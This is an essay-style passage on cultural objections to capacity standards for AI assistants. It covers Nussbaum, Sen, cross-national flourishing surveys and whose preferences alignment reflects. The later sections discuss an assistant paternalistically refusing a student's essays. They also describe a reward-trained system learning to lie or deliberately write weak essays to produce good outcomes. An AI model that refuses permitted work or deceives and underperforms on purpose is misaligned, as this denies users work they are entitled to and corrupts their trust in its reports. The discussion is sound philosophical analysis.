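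African philosophers also disagree about this. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye objected that Menkiti gives the community too much authority, since people also have a capacity for moral judgement that lets them criticise its practices. Gyekye was himself a communitarian, yet his objection resembles the argument for protecting judgement and doubt. So anyone who rejects the capacity standard on behalf of "African values" has to say which African philosophers they mean.

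People disagree even about how memory should be used. Many Muslim children in Indonesia and Pakistan memorize the entire Qur'an in Arabic, often before they understand the language. A teacher from another tradition might call this rote learning and welcome an assistant that explained each verse and recited it on request. The children's own teachers would say the assistant had taken over what they were trying to teach.

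### The dispute over Nussbaum's list

Nussbaum met the same objections when she proposed her ten central capabilities as a minimum for every country. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in 2003 that parts of the list seemed to reflect the life of a highly educated Western woman with artistic interests, rather than what poor women in India had told Nussbaum they wanted. The philosopher Alison Jaggar objected that Nussbaum invites people to propose changes but in effect keeps the authority to decide which ones to accept.

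Nussbaum had already given part of her answer in "Non-Relative Virtues" (1988). She starts from situations that almost everyone faces. People everywhere fear injury and death, have bodily appetites, and must divide scarce resources. She then defines each virtue thinly, as whatever it is to act well in one of these situations. Courage is acting well in the face of danger, so a Spartan and a Quaker who disagree about courage are giving rival accounts of the same thing, and one account may be better.

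Doubt fits this pattern. Everyone has to rely on claims they cannot check, made by people who may be mistaken or lying, and doubting well means handling this situation well. Newman and Mill are then disagreeing about the same subject. Nussbaum considers the objection that culture shapes even the fear of death, so people have no common starting point. She accepts that culture shapes this fear, but points out that people from distant cultures recognise each other's experiences well enough to argue about them. People therefore share a question, but anyone who wants to score a test of how well someone doubts also needs an answer to it.

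Her later defences are political. She borrows John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles for their own reasons. A Catholic could protect practical reason because God gave it to us, and an atheist because we have nothing else to rely on. She also keeps the items general so that each country can specify them for itself. Because of its different history, Germany can ban antisemitic speech that the United States permits, and both countries can still protect free expression.

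Finally, Nussbaum's list protects opportunities and leaves people free to ignore them. The Old Order Amish, who think it wrong to take part in politics, can accept a right to vote that they will never use. This defence works less well for faculties, which fade without practice, so a capacity standard requires more of such a community than her list does.

Sen has refused to draw up a list. In 2004 he explained that he has nothing against listing capabilities, but objects to "one predetermined canonical list" that theorists choose without public discussion. The right list also depends on its purpose and when it is made. He observes that India's planners could reasonably concentrate on basic education and health at independence in 1947, but that the internet later made communicating across the world an important capability too. By the same reasoning, a list for AI assistants might include the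 ability to check a machine's answer, which hardly anyone needed in 1979, when Sen first lectured on capabilities.

Nussbaum replies that someone who praises freedom without saying which freedoms matter cannot object when a factory owner claims the freedom to pollute. She is right that a developer needs to specify some of the freedoms that matter, and the public discussion Sen calls for is hard to arrange for a product released in most countries on the same day.

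The economist and philosopher Ingrid Robeyns offers a way to choose a list without claiming that it is permanent. The people who draw up the list should write it down, defend it in public, explain their method, and fit it to the context. They should list what matters ideally before listing what they can measure, and check that nothing important is missing and that no item reduces to another. Applied to the four faculties, this procedure would expose the overlap between doubt and judgement. Care would stay on the ideal list even if nobody could test it well enough for the practical one, so readers could see what the developer had left out.

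It matters who takes part, because a company could follow most of these steps with a committee of its own employees. Laukkonen and colleagues want general base models that communities can adapt, with many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. That would let a Qur'an school and a secular university protect memory in different ways. It would also let a school board decide that its pupils' assistant never questions the board's beliefs. Local control would then still impose a view on pupils who had no vote.

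### What people in 22 countries report

If the things that make life go well differed completely between countries, a shared list of them would not be worth attempting. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results of a survey that allows a partial test of whether they do. The survey asked 202,898 people in 22 countries about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and money. Twelve of these questions, each scored from 0 to 10, make up its flourishing index.

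Adults who suffered abuse as children, or felt like outsiders in their families, report lower flourishing almost everywhere in the sample. Other patterns are less consistent. Married people score higher than single people in most countries, but 0.39 points lower in India and 0.35 points lower in Tanzania.

In *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples*, Zambelli, Tse and colleagues (2025) used the same data to study how the twelve answers relate to one another. In the combined data, 51 of the 66 pairs of answers were positively linked even after the researchers accounted for the other ten answers. But a model that gave each country its own pattern of links fitted better than one that gave all countries the same pattern. The link between mental health and happiness, for instance, was 0.36 in Australia and absent in Nigeria.

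This fits Nussbaum's idea of a general list that is specified locally fairly well, but the evidence is limited. The researchers chose the questions, and people in different countries may understand them differently. The index also measures how well people say they are doing and has no items on memory, judgement or doubt, so it cannot show how anyone would rank the faculties.

One result that bears on doubt is that people who attended religious services more than once a week averaged 7.67 on the index, compared with 6.86 for those who never went. The gap ran in the same direction in every country, from 2.33 points in Hong Kong to 0.15 in India, where it could be due to chance. Happier people may be more able to attend, so this does not prove that faith makes people flourish, let alone that doubt makes them miserable. But a developer who counts every loss of faith as a gain in doubt should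 consider what else the person may be losing.

The choice of measure also affects which countries seem to do well. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, which covers 1.2 million people in 162 countries between 2009 and 2019, compares a flourishing index with Cantril's ladder, on which people rate their lives from the worst possible to the best possible. Indonesia ranked 10th on the index but 89th on the ladder, and Uzbekistan ranked 5th and 59th. Using any single measure as the goal for the whole world therefore means taking a side on what a good life is.

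### Whose preferences and whose values

The rival standards face the same objection. Engagement, for example, depends on culture even though a message counts the same wherever it comes from. Where people think it rude to break off a conversation, users will keep typing after they have lost interest, and the company will mistake their politeness for interest.

Aligning a model to preferences means aligning it to particular people's preferences. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, it relied on about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, by Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, quotes the OpenAI researchers' admission that they had aligned the model to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers" and not to human values more broadly.

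Several teams have since compared models' answers with opinion surveys. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found that training on human feedback moved models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. Durmus and colleagues then compared one of Anthropic's models with surveys from many countries. Its answers most resembled those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of that language's speakers. When Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) told three versions of GPT-4 to answer as someone from a given country, the answers moved closer to that country's survey responses for 71% to 81% of countries.

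These comparisons are less reliable than they look. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the results depend heavily on details such as how researchers present the questions, and that a model's match with a culture on some issues does not predict its match on others. Companies have also since replaced the models tested in all these studies. Perhaps the most useful finding for developers comes from Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the replies of 21 leading models. Hiring raters from more countries achieves little if all the replies they choose between reflect similar values.

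Researchers seldom say whose values they have in mind. Smart and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with values, published between 2016 and 2024. They report that 79% do not define values, 82% use preferences as a proxy for them, and 91% do not name any group of people whose values a system should follow. They also describe a trend towards "alignment without humans", in which language models replace human raters because people are slow and expensive. This gives the people whose values are at issue even less chance to object.

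The reviewers started from four well-known papers, all about assistants or training from human feedback, and followed the citations. A sample chosen this way will contain many papers about preferences, so 82% probably overstates their dominance in the field as a whole. Some of the other figures are also doubtful. According to the review, 29 papers give the number of raters, but 77% of the papers with human raters do not. If the 29 are the remaining 23%, about 126 papers had human raters, but the sample contains only 94 papers. Pairs of reviewers also agreed only 53% of the time on whether a paper's idea of values was thick or thin, compared with about 85% on whether it relied on preferences or principles.

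The review gives defenders of capacities little support. Smart and colleagues want developers to treat values as things people make in particular social settings, and they criticise psychologists who claim to have found a fixed set of basic values in every culture. A universal list of four faculties is open to the same criticism, especially if it comes with no account of who was consulted.

### A floor for every culture

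In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (June 2026), Kazeev and Phan argued for the opposite response. They think developers should stop trying to represent everyone's values, because many widely held values do harm. An assistant faithful to local opinion would, for example, help with the violent discipline of children. They report that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer such discipline in a given month, and that hitting children at home remains legal in more than 130 jurisdictions.

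They propose a minimum standard that no culture's preferences can override. The system's objective is competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, but it must stay factually accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond that minimum, they want an assistant to adapt to surface conventions, such as language and formality, and to real trade-offs, such as family duty against personal ambition, where no outside fact makes either side correct.

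Kazeev and Phan anticipate the charge that this minimum standard is a product of the Western Enlightenment. They concede that their choice belongs to a tradition, but answer that each item can be checked against something other than opinion. The accuracy of a claim can be checked against the facts, and the competence of advice against its results. They also argue that people with almost any goals need accurate information and predictable rules.

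This is a good defence of accuracy, but their floor excludes less than they claim. They say it keeps a system from endorsing caste segregation and domestic violence. But an assistant could give a father accurate, honest and lawful advice on how to beat his son in most places where that is legal. It would have to admit that beating harms children, but no fact about harm settles how much weight a father's authority should have against that harm. To rule out such help, they need a further principle about how people should treat one another. Some of their survey evidence is also weaker than it sounds. Roughly nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt told pollsters that getting jobs through connections is common, but people can say this and still hate the practice.

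Their floor also does nothing for the student. A competent, honest and lawful assistant could write all her essays if her university allowed it. But part of their answer to the cultural objection also works for a capacity standard. Memory, much of judgement, and doubt in the narrow sense of telling sound arguments from unsound ones can all be tested against something other than local approval. Care can't be tested this way, or at least not nearly as well, so it is the capacity developers have most reason to let communities define for themselves.

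### Refusing, slowing down and teaching

Mill gave one of the best arguments for the capacity standard, but his own views also show how dangerous it can be. *On Liberty* opposes interfering with adults for their own good, but Mill excluded "backward" societies from this protection because he thought their people could not yet improve through free discussion. He considered despotism legitimate for them if it aimed at their improvement, and he worked for the East India Company for 35 years. A company that scored its users' judgement and gave low scorers less say over their AI assistants would repeat his mistake.

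Refusing to write the student's essay is paternalistic when a general assistant would write one for another adult but refuses her for her own good. The refusal matters more if every large company adopts the same rule, because she then has no alternative. Many refusals are not paternalistic. An assistant that refuses because she would be cheating her classmates is protecting other people. A human tutor who refuses to ghostwrite is deciding what work he will do, and she can hire someone else. A company can likewise sell an assistant that only tutors, as long as it says so.

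Slowing down is easier to justify. Mill would let us seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Suppose a man who hasn't slept for three days tells an assistant at 3 a.m. to send his boss a resignation letter. The assistant could write the letter at once and offer to send it in the morning. Even if resigning is a good idea, he may not be in a state to decide, and waiting a few hours does him little harm. This reasoning doesn't apply to the student, who makes her request calmly every week.

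Teaching a user instead of doing what she asked can be more disrespectful than refusing, though it sounds kinder. If she asks for an essay and the assistant replies with five questions without explaining why, it has replaced her purpose with its own. It could instead write the essay and add a short note on how the argument works, which she can skip.

Deceiving her would be even worse. An assistant trained to improve her writing might learn to claim that it can't write essays, or to write deliberately weak ones. Kazeev and Phan call this the paternalism loophole. A system rewarded for good outcomes will learn that some lies produce them, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works so that a patient keeps taking it. They therefore treat honesty as a limit that no benefit can override. Within that limit, the system can only choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest doctor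 does. A capacity standard needs the same limit, because people can't exercise judgement about an assistant that lies to them about what it is doing.

### Three answers

| | When the student asks on Sunday night | Who decides what is good for her | If her preference has adapted to poor options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect the request | writes the essay, after pointing out any mistake of fact | she does, each time | the assistant serves the adapted preference |
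| Follow terms she set in advance | keeps to the limit she chose in September | she does, at an earlier time | works only if she set the terms before she adapted |
| Protect a minimum | writes the essay unless this would push her judgement or doubt too low | whoever sets the minimum | works, but may treat a free choice as an adapted one |

A great advantage of respecting her request is that no company has to judge how she should live. The weakness is that her requests will change if she stops believing she can write.

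Letting her set the terms corresponds to what Laukkonen and colleagues call consented guidance, as opposed to "technocratic imposition". They compare it to hiring a doctor or lawyer, whom people consult for their superior judgement while keeping the final decision. The terms are harder to apply if she changes her mind. Suppose she tells the assistant in September to refuse her a third finished essay, then asks for one in November. If the assistant gives in at once, her instruction has no effect, but if it never gives in, she can't change the terms even when her father is in hospital. Odysseus ordered his sailors to keep him tied to the mast whatever he said, but only until the ship had passed the Sirens. She could similarly set an end date and name her exceptions, or agree that any change takes effect two days later.

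Most people never change their settings, however, so the company's default would decide for them. Asking everyone once, with neither option preselected, would avoid that. But asking would not help a student who grew up hearing that girls like her don't write, since she would choose finished essays as readily in September as in November.

Only the third answer works well for preferences like hers, because it doesn't depend on what she wants. It is also the most intrusive. To apply it, the assistant would have to keep estimating her judgement and doubt, and it would often be wrong. Suppose one student in ten has an adapted preference, and the assistant correctly classifies 80% of the students in each group. Of 1,000 students, it would flag 80 of the 100 who have adapted, but also 180 of the 900 who haven't. If it refused everyone it flagged, more than two thirds of its refusals would override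 a choice that needed no correction.

The philosopher Serene Khader, who has studied adaptive preferences in development work, draws a more useful conclusion from suspicions like these. People who seem to accept deprivation have often made a sensible trade-off among few options, and they can usually explain it. Suspicion is therefore a reason to talk to them and widen their options, rather than to overrule them. A developer could apply the minimum to adults in this way, by always keeping an offer to teach available and never withholding the essay to enforce the minimum. The assistant might offer to help the student write just the opening paragraph herself this week. If she says no, it should write the whole essay, and it can offer again next month.
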